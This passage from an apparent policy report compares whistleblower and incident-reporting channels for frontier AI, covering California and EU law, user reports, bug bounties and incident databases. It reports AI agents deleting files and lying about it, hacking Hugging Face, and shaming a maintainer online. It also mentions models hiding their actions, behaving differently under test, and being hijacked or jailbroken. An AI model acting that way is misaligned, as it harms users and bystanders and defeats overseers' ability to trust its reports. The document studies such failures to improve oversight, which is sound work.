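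According to LawAI, OES also lacks clear power to make a company change anything, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken a law. The Attorney General can use other laws, however. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and blamed it on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). He sued even though the hack fell below the threshold for a report to OES, which gives an insider with evidence of carelessness another reason to choose the Attorney General over the OES form.

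### The European tool

The AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool on November 24, 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. The tool encrypts reports and gives senders a secure mailbox where they can follow progress and answer the AI Office's questions while remaining anonymous.

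For more than eight months, the tool offered confidentiality without full legal protection. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, but only from August 2, 2026. Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the Act only if the same facts also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't postpone the whistleblower provision, so protection should have begun on schedule. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier AI insiders, have applied since August 2025.

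The Directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed workers and people who work for contractors and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. If our three witnesses worked in the developer's Dublin office, all three would qualify on the same terms. Each would need reasonable grounds to believe that the information they reported was true and concerned a breach. Someone who reports anonymously is still protected if the company later identifies them.

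Breaches include acts that defeat a rule's purpose as well as acts that violate its text, and reports of likely future breaches are also covered. Employers can't enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If someone who reports a breach suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report.

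Under the Directive, national authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. That would be too slow for a model that is still running, but if the authority takes no appropriate action by the deadline, the Directive protects a reporter who then goes public. It also protects immediate publication in an emergency. SB 53 has no equivalent for a Californian who never hears back from the Attorney General.

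California protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, whereas the European Directive protects only reports of a breach or something close to one. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, so a dangerous practice will often breach it. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far it covers an accident with an unreleased model in a laboratory, like the ones the three witnesses saw.

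An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but if the engineer were fired for it, California law would probably apply, and SB 53's list of protected recipients includes no foreign agency. Most frontier models come from American companies, so many of the best-informed people could use the European tool only at their own risk.

The AI Office's one advantage over OES is its power over the companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

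Outsiders can't judge from this how well the tool works. Under the Directive, national governments have a duty to send the Commission yearly figures on reports and investigations, but that duty doesn't cover tips the AI Office receives directly. If the office grouped its figures across companies, it could publish the number of reports, the share from insiders and its median reply time without exposing anyone.

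### New York, Illinois and Congress

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's law, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 all define a critical safety incident identically. A near miss that doesn't meet this definition therefore doesn't have to be reported under any of the three laws, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to it.

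The states differ more in their general whistleblower laws. New York protects current and former employees and independent contractors who warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, they normally have to try telling the employer before going to the government, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Illinois also protects employees who warn of such dangers. The contractor in our example would be considerably better protected reporting the same danger from the developer's New York office.

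No federal law fills these gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. If Congress or a federal agency sets suitable reporting standards, OES can let developers follow those instead of California's, so they might not have to file everything twice.

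Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do more for the three witnesses than any incident-reporting law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. The bill covers reports inside the company as well as to the government, so it would also avoid the gap that left Paul Somers without Dodd-Frank protection. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

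## Reports from users and outside researchers

Most people who see a frontier model misbehave don't work for the company that trained it. The German wiki's moderator, for example, noticed the activity of OpenAI's agents months before the public heard about it. Users and bystanders see models in situations that test teams didn't anticipate, but they can't read the company's logs and often can't tell a dangerous fault from an ordinary mistake.

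Users also far outnumber insiders. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the European Union, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. If one in 10,000 of them sent a report each year, OpenAI would receive nearly 16,000 a year, slightly more than the SEC received in fiscal 2025 from everyone except its two repeat filers.

Users' complaints can reveal faults that a company's own tests missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people soon complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji et al., 2025) points out that this fault was unusually easy to notice, because it seemed to affect everyone and made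 for funny or alarming posts. A fault that harms a small group or needs a long explanation may never spread on social media.

### What a user can do today

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users report a message by tapping the thumbs-down button, selecting an issue and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". It also has a web form for reporting conversations and other content that may break the law or its terms of use. Anthropic gives users an email address for reporting safety issues and jailbreaks. The form described in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* requires a link to the conversation or other content.

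These routes suit a user who has received harmful text. They are less suitable for someone whose agent deleted files and then lied about it, because the harm was in what the agent did. They work even less well for bystanders. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent was someone else's, so he had no conversation to link to or message to mark with a thumbs-down. People in his position may not know which company's model was involved. In California they can use the state's incident form, but only some of these events would meet its definitions.

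Outside researchers can also report through bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. The main programs cover model behavior very unevenly.

| Program | Who can take part | Model behavior it covers | Model behavior it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Harmful actions by agents, including agents that an attacker has hijacked | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Invited researchers | Jailbreaks that defeat a set of biosafety tests | Other subjects |
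| Anthropic's bounty for its infrastructure and code | Security researchers | None | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements |
| Anthropic's bounty for model safeguards | Invited researchers | Ways around its safety filters | Other faults |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security researchers | Attacks that alter a user's data or leak it | Jailbreaks and alignment problems |

OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty in March and has since raised the top reward in its private biology program from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company limited participation so it could give researchers timely feedback. Google pays up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but told researchers that a reward program was the wrong format for problems with a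 model's output and asks them to report those problems through its products instead.

A bounty works best when a fault has a clear fix. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is a reasonable use of a bounty budget, but it favors faults that engineers already understand. Nobody may know how to fix a model that occasionally hides what it has done, so a researcher who documents this behavior is less likely to be paid than one who finds a web page that leaks data.

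OpenAI also requires a reported attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but an attack that works one time in ten could still be serious. If criminals tried it on 10,000 users, they would hijack about 1,000 agents.

### How companies respond

For users in the European Union, OpenAI publishes yearly counts of the notices it receives about illegal or prohibited content and its median time to act on them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains two features that make these figures hard to use. OpenAI sorts notices by what the user alleged, even if its reviewers later found a different violation or none. It also calculates the median time for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory has. If one subcategory had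 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, and two others had ten notices each, with medians of one and two hours, OpenAI would publish a median of two hours, although a typical notice took about 100.

A small test suggests that users who report harmful responses often get no reply. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and got ChatGPT to produce material on self-harm and eating disorders. In September 2025 they reported the 20 worst responses separately through OpenAI's web form. Two weeks later OpenAI had sent one reply, which didn't identify the report it was answering. By comparison, corporate ethics hotlines left only about 10% of Soltes's test messages unanswered.

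All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single case. It may also have read them without replying, but a user who gets no reply can't tell whether a report led to a fix or was never opened.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security researchers' reports to its infrastructure bounty within three business days. It also provides an address for user safety reports, but gives no deadline for acknowledging them.

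### Passing one flaw to several developers

Text that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on models from other companies. The person who discovers it must currently find the right channel at each company and fill in a separate form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms required between four and about 20 fields, and one had 53 fields in total. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

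Their remedy builds on an earlier proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and consists of a single form that produces a standard report. It accepts any flaw, meaning any condition or behavior that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harmful effects. It therefore takes in near misses as well as actual harm. The process has four steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
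2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30 fields, covering such things as the system affected, the harm, and how to reproduce the flaw.
3. Software turns the answers into a file that other organizations' computers can read. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone.
4. If the reporter agrees, the software sends the file to the developers of the systems named in it, and to security agencies, coordinating bodies and incident databases.

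A researcher who finds that the same text defeats three companies' models could therefore notify all three at once, but a fourth company, whose model the researcher never tried, might not hear about it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a coordination center at which organizations subscribe to tags. For example, Meta could follow reports about one of its Llama models, while a government agency followed everything about cybersecurity. If developers subscribed to tags for types of flaw as well as for their own models, the fourth company would get the warning too.

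Sending a report to more recipients also makes an unrepaired flaw more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the reporter choose who receives them. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and the team changed it in response to their comments. The team has not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

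### Safe harbor for outside researchers

Outside researchers don't risk being fired by the AI company, but the company can close their accounts or sue them. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, which safety testing involves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers responded by choosing safer subjects or telling only close contacts what they had found. The paper's evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among its many authors and their colleagues, so it can't establish how common the effects are.

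The paper proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. To prevent criminals from claiming the same protection, trusted universities or nonprofits could decide which researchers qualify. Alternatively, companies could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

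Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 include the legal promise but let the company decide, in its "sole determination", whether someone acted in good faith. The rules do not commit Anthropic to keeping the researcher's account open. Jailbreaks fall outside the program, so it is unclear whether the legal promise covers someone who studies them.

Anthropic's rules would also complicate automatic sharing. Researchers may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but they need Anthropic's written confirmation before telling a third party about one in Anthropic's systems. Sending the same report to a public database on the first day could break that rule. A safe harbor for shared reports would need to name the coordinating bodies that researchers may always notify.

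### Public incident databases

Several public databases collect AI incidents from all companies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known, which both rely mainly on news articles.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
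| How it finds them | Volunteers submit articles and other documents | Software scans a news service |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| A known problem | Depends on what volunteers happen to read | May split one event when articles appear more than four days apart |

Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but 123 named contributors have supplied 84% of the submissions, an average of 40 each. Nearly all of its press articles are in English, and only a small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach it, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large AI companies in English-speaking countries.

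Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass to appear in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it and disclose it, and then the people who run the database must find the report and judge it relevant. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, only one in 64 would appear in the database.

The incidents that get recorded are also unusual, because sudden and dramatic harm makes news, while a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely does. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone involved in a lawsuit, and none came from a child. Developers can use such a database to learn about known kinds of harm, but they are unlikely to find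 a problem there that only one user has seen.

Social media posts don't depend on press coverage, but they bring in much more noise. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for signs that AI systems had pursued goals their users did not want or had hidden what they were doing. They collected posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation, and used language models to filter them.

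| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick first check | 183,420 |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Only about one in 205 of the posts that passed the first check also passed the second. To limit fakes, the researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and posts with a more ordinary explanation. On a test set of 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human experts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that software can do much of the sorting, but not that all 698 incidents happened as described, because the developers did not check them against their own logs.

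Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first check rose by a factor of only 1.7. More discussion of the subject therefore can't easily explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain it, because five times as many agents would produce about five times as many incidents even if each agent was as reliable as before.

### Finding a signal among unverified reports

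Drug regulators have long worked with reports they can't verify one by one. In the United States, patients and health professionals can report suspected side effects of drugs to the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch program, and those of vaccines to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the agency runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Neither requires proof that the product caused the problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that Britain's Yellow Card scheme also accepts reports from patients, which are useful in aggregate even though some are unreliable.

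One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Dai and colleagues explain that VAERS staff look for problems reported more often than the background rate would predict. A high number gives officials a reason to investigate, but they need other research to establish the cause.

One common calculation compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for all the others. Applied to AI models, it might look like this:

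| | Model A | All other models |
|---|---|---|
| All user reports | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reports of deleted files | 60 | 90 |
| Share about deleted files | 6% | 1% |

The ratio of the two shares is 6, so someone should examine how Model A handles files. The calculation works even if most users never report anything, provided they are about equally reluctant to report every kind of problem. It also doesn't require knowing how many people use each model.

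Publicity can break that condition. Suppose a news story about Model A deleting files prompts 60 more of its users to report old cases. The share rises to 120 out of 1,060, or 11%, and the ratio nearly doubles to 11, though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Analysts should record when each event happened as well as when the report arrived, and treat a jump just after a news story with caution.

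A developer knows how much people use its models, so it can calculate the rate of reports per task, which an outsider can't. If reports of deleted files double while the number of agent tasks triples, each task has become less likely to produce a report. Mengesha and colleagues recommend separating harm from exposure in this way for all AI incident monitoring. Developers could let outsiders do the same by publishing usage figures for each model and type of task.

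### What user reports need that staff reports don't

Unlike an engineer, who can tell an investigator where to find the log, a user may not know which version of the model answered. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model and version, the user's location, and whether the person reached the model through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. A report button can fill in most of this automatically and, with the user's consent, attach the full conversation and a record of the agent's actions. Users should be able to remove private passages before submitting the report. For bystanders, the form should accept a web page, an email or a server record in place of a conversation.

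Attachments also carry a legal risk that is rare in staff reports, because possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. Longpre and colleagues therefore stop such reports at the start and direct the sender to the proper authorities.

Software also has to group duplicate reports before people read them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days, and checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. Anthropic's bounty pays only the first person to report a fault. That is a fair way to give rewards, but later reports still help investigators because they may show that the fault occurs in another language or product. The company should keep every report, link duplicates to one case, and let a reviewer split the case if it contains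 two faults.

The developer has to try to reproduce what the user saw, and one attempt is rarely enough because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a fault occurs in 2% of runs, 20 attempts have only a 33% chance of producing it at least once, and a 95% chance requires 149 attempts. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, and the environment an agent was working in may no longer exist. If the developer can't reproduce the fault, it should therefore lower the report's priority but keep the report open. If the original log confirms the user's account, the developer doesn't need to reproduce the fault to know that it happened.

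## How the programs compare on who reports and why

| Program | Recipient | Typical reporter | Anonymity | Award | Protection | Yearly volume | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal channel | Compliance team | No data; open to staff and contractors | Optional | None | Company's promise | Not published | None published |
| Corporate ethics hotlines | Employer | Employees | 55% at the median organization | None | Company policy and some federal law | 1.65 reports per 100 employees (median) | 44% of investigated reports confirmed (median) |
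| SEC | Regulator | Insiders (62% of award recipients in 2024) | Optional, but only through a lawyer for an award | 10–30% of money collected | Dodd-Frank Act | About 27,000 tips | 48 people received awards |
| False Claims Act | Justice Department and a court | Insiders | None, though the suit starts in secret | 15–30% of proceeds | The act itself | 979 suits | None comparable |
| US hospital incident reporting | Hospital's safety team | Nurses | Varies | None | Varies | No national count | Staff reported 14% of harm events (2008 sample) |
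| NHS guardians | Local guardian | Health workers | 12% | None | British whistleblowing law | 37,770 cases | 76% would speak up again |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Pilots (69%) | Confidential, then anonymous | None | Waiver of most penalties for honest mistakes | About 126,000 reports | None; NASA does not verify reports |
| California's SB 53 | Company or state | No data; aimed at safety staff | Guaranteed only inside the company | None | State law, strongest for safety staff | First totals due from January 2027 | None yet |
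| EU AI Office tool | Regulator | No data; open to people who work with model providers | Optional | None | EU law, for breaches | Not published | None published |
| User reports to AI companies | Developer | Users and researchers | Often unavailable | Bounties for some faults | Promises to some researchers | No overall count | OpenAI sent 1 reply to 20 test reports |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the programs, because each figure measures something different. NAVEX's 44% is the share of decided reports that investigators confirmed. The SEC's 48 awards went only to people whose tips led to penalties above $1 million, often years later. If companies counted only hotline reports that ended in a penalty of that size, their figure would fall close to zero, even though the reports would be just as accurate. The hospital figure is based on accidents instead of reports, and the guardians'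 figure covers only workers who gave feedback.

Report volumes are also hard to compare, because a nurse can log a fall in minutes, while a False Claims Act suit needs a lawyer and may take years. Anonymity also means different things in different programs. A corporate hotline may never receive the sender's name, the SEC learns it before paying an award, and NASA has it at first but does not keep it.

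The channels for insiders at frontier AI companies have no published figures, so the evidence on those insiders still comes from individual cases and from whistleblowers in other industries.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Program statistics contain little about motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people chosen at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

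| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organization they reported | 90–93% |
| Apparently had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Apparently had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Reported internally first | 50% |
| Made their last report externally | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

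The ranges reflect gaps in the sources. For example, seventeen people certainly suffered retaliation, and three more may have. About 80% of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees, so the study has less evidence about junior staff.

The motives overlap, and as few as 7% of the whistleblowers had only a moral one. Beri and Baker tried to correct for people's tendency to describe themselves as selfless by comparing several accounts of each case and looking at colleagues who had stayed silent. They still found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and unclear evidence in the other four. Because nearly everyone in the sample had a moral motive, it can't explain why these people reported and their colleagues didn't.

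The obstacles whistleblowers faced are more useful for designing a hotline. At least 47% risked losing standing among the people around them, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. All of them reported anyway, but colleagues who stayed silent may well have had stronger doubts.

### Which findings survive the selection

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports and overrepresents famous ones. This can badly distort the split between internal and external first reports. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 900 of them first to their employer and 100 first to an outsider. If 1% of the internal reports and 9% of the external ones become famous, a list of famous cases will contain nine of each, even though 90% of people reported internally first.

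*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017), a British study with roughly the opposite bias, suggests that something like this happened. It examined an advice line's notes on 868 people who had raised a concern at work. This sample favors failures, because people whose employer has fixed the problem and thanked them have little reason to call an advice line. About 90% had first gone to someone inside the organization, usually their line manager. The internal share fell to 72% on the second attempt, 60% on the third and 45% on the fourth, though only 22 people had made a fourth attempt.

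Beri and Baker's even split is therefore a poor guide to where most people report first. Their finding that people move toward outside recipients is much more reliable, because it appears both in a sample of successes and in a sample of mostly failures.

The finding that most reporters are insiders also holds up, though the share is probably below 90%, since insiders made up 62% of the SEC's award recipients. Kesselheim and colleagues' interviews with drug-company whistleblowers provide some evidence of moral motives, although that sample too included only successful suits.

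The 13% figure for anonymity is unreliable because journalists and campaigners find it easier to tell a story about a named person, and someone who stays anonymous rarely gets onto a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker think this bias explains much of why the figure is so low, but add that severe stress may also have kept some people from protecting themselves.

The retaliation figure also doesn't show what an ordinary employee can expect. Of the 868 British callers, 331 had a recorded response from management to their first attempt. In that group, 64% faced reprisals short of dismissal, 29% lost their jobs and only 7% got support. Even if none of the other callers faced retaliation, about 35% of the whole sample did after speaking up once. In research for Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, most participating whistleblowers also felt that their employer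 had victimized them. People with bad experiences are probably overrepresented in all three studies, so the risk across everyone who reports is probably lower, but these sources don't allow a reliable estimate.

### Named and anonymous AI cases

AIWI, the nonprofit that assessed OpenAI's policy, has reviewed cases closer to frontier AI. It identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published six involving named people by March 2026.

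| Case | Concern | First recipient | Change that AIWI links to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI risks and secrecy about them | Public and regulators | Influence on SB 53 |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Public and regulators | Influence on EU and British online safety laws |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google | Google ended the project |
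| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | Google | Changes to Google's AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety of cars and their self-driving features | Tesla | Recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI tool | Microsoft | New safety features |

AIWI's newsletter suggests that all six cases began internally, but its list of cases labels only four that way. Four out of six fits both Beri and Baker's 50% and the British 90%, so the review doesn't show which is closer for AI insiders.

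AIWI also says that every case had some effect on the company. This is unsurprising because AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case with no effect would be hard to find. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

The personal outcomes varied, and not every career was ruined. According to AIWI, three of the six people founded AI accountability organizations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth, by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. None of the six cases involved a frontier model escaping its developer's control, so they are better evidence about disputes with management than about accident reports.

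AIWI has also collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which the sources were mostly anonymous. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* points out that these 16 disclosures from a single year outnumber the group's named cases from nearly a decade. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because AIWI chose which cases to publish and plans to add more. Some of the 16 are about business problems, such as slow progress on data centers, and several relied on outsiders, including Pentagon officials. But the disclosures still show that many people with inside knowledge of AI companies will talk if they can stay unnamed.

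OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, too late for AIWI's review to include their case. The case shows another way named cases can mislead, because the researchers made their complaints public only after losing their jobs. If dismissal is often what makes a dispute public, dismissals will be far more common among public cases than in ordinary reporting. OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three for raising concerns.

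### Why anonymity varies so much

Selection explains why anonymity is rare among famous whistleblowers, but anonymity also varies between ordinary programs. The contrast between web forms and NHS guardians suggests that much of this variation comes from how people report. Safecall (2026), a British hotline provider, found that 56% of its reports were anonymous and 71% came through the web.

People who use a hotline have often told a manager first, so removing their name from the report may not hide who they are. Only 4% of the British callers had gone first to a specialist channel, such as a hotline, an audit team or a compliance office. Of the 66 whose last recorded report went to such a channel, 12 had raised the concern only once. For most of the others, a manager already knew who was worried. Vandekerckhove and Phillips therefore advise the staff of these channels to warn people about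 this, and to investigate on the assumption that others know who reported.

Beri and Baker suggest that publicity can also protect people, because someone whose name is widely known may be harder to punish quietly. This makes sense for a person who has already gone to the press, but it is no reason to ask for names on a first report. Two of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity later had it broken. AI companies also have unusually good tools for finding a source. AIWI cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents to identify which employees had seen leaked information.

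### Awards and immunity suit different reporters

The SEC and aviation programs treat a reporter's own involvement differently because they are meant for different reporters. SEC awards encourage people to reveal someone else's violation, and the SEC may reduce an award if the reporter took part in the misconduct, since paying a culprit in full would reward the violation. Aviation's waiver is designed to encourage pilots to report their own unintentional mistakes.

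An AI engineer could cause an accident by mistake and then see a manager hide it, and so have both their own mistake and someone else's wrongdoing to report. Rules that treated the engineer as a participant in the wrongdoing would discourage the person who knows how the accident began from reporting it. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were somewhat complicit in the wrongdoing, so mixed cases are not rare outside AI.

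Awards are also poorly suited to most AI accidents because they depend on a penalty. By March 2026, the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An insider hoping for an SEC award for reporting a dangerous model would be relying on a kind of case the agency has rarely brought under Atkins.

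Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay 10% to 30% of the penalty, or more if penalties are too low to make up for the careers people give up. They add that an award must be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and a supposed whistleblower could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit. Only four of the 30 people in their cases used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases offer little evidence about how well awards work. The recommendation rests mainly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.

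They also argue that many false tips do little harm if the office rarely penalizes an innocent company. That is reasonable for fraud, where the penalty comes after an investigation, but less convincing for accidents, because the safe response to a credible warning may be to stop a model before anyone has checked the facts. A company could then lose days of work to a mistaken report, even if investigators later reject it.

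Immunity like a pilot's needs a regulator with a penalty to waive. For AI engineers, the promise would have to bind their employer instead.

### Why people start inside, and why they leave

Most people tell their employer first because they expect the employer to fix the problem. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite interviews that Rothschild and Miethe conducted with more than 200 American whistleblowers, many of whom had not thought of themselves as whistleblowers when they first spoke up. They considered reporting outside the organization only after raising the concern internally twice, and almost never foresaw the consequences. Managers' attempts to discredit or punish them often made them determined to continue.

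This helps explain why so much retaliation follows internal reports. But like AIWI's figure for corporate retaliation cases, it doesn't prove that reporting outside the organization is safer.

Outside recipients seemed more effective to the British callers. Of those who went first to a line manager, 11% thought that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation had begun, compared with 53% of those who went first to a regulator. The 53% figure comes from just 19 people, who may have had clearer evidence or more serious concerns. Both figures also rely on the callers' own judgments of the results.

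Advice to report internally first therefore works better for some events than others. In the British study, the suspected wrongdoer ranked above the person reporting in 72% of cases, so an internal report could easily reach someone with a reason to bury it. But an AI accident may have no wrongdoer, and the team running the model can stop it sooner than any regulator could.

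## Requirements for a frontier AI hotline, with a worked example

No existing program would suit a frontier AI company without changes, but a good design could combine parts of several. It would meet about ten requirements, some much better supported by evidence than others.

| Requirement | Main support | Strength of support | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept near misses and dangers that break no law | Hospital staff reported 14% of harm events, mainly because they did not see the rest as reportable | Strong | More reports to read | Trivial reports could hide serious ones |
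| Admit contractors, former staff and outside evaluators | California's law leaves a contractor who sees a near miss unprotected | Moderate; nobody has measured how much they would report | New contract terms | More people could leak secrets |
| Offer several recipients, one outside management | In 72% of British cases, the suspected wrongdoer outranked the reporter | Moderate | An outside office | Each recipient may assume another is acting |
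| Allow anonymous two-way messages | Most reports at the median company are anonymous, but few senders log back in | Moderate | Secure software | Investigators confirm fewer anonymous reports |
| Employ readers who understand models | Compliance offices gave opposite answers about a parking lot | Moderate | Scarce, expensive staff | Most experts have ties to an AI company |
| Protect trade secrets and hazardous details | A leaked report could help others copy a dangerous capability | Weak; mostly argument | Restricted storage | Other companies may not learn the lesson |
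| Set deadlines and report back | OpenAI had about six weeks between early warning signs and the Hugging Face break-in | Strong for urgent reports, moderate for feedback | Staff on call at all hours | Rushed investigations may miss real problems |
| Ban retaliation, and check for it after the case closes | Many British callers faced reprisals | Strong that it happens, weak on what prevents it | Reviews of pay and dismissals | Poor performers could use a report as a shield |
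| Punish only reports the sender knew were untrue | American reward programs show little sign of deliberate lies | Moderate | Time lost to honest mistakes | A malicious report could halt valuable work |
| Publish statistics and allow test reports | One in five large companies had an obstacle on its hotline | Strong for tests, moderate for statistics | Small | Small numbers could identify a reporter |

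### Who can report, and about what

The draft of California's 2025 policy report seemed to suggest that whistleblowers who warn of a danger that breaks no law should be protected only if the company has violated its own policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. A company hotline should likewise accept reports of any serious danger, even one that doesn't violate the company's safety policy.

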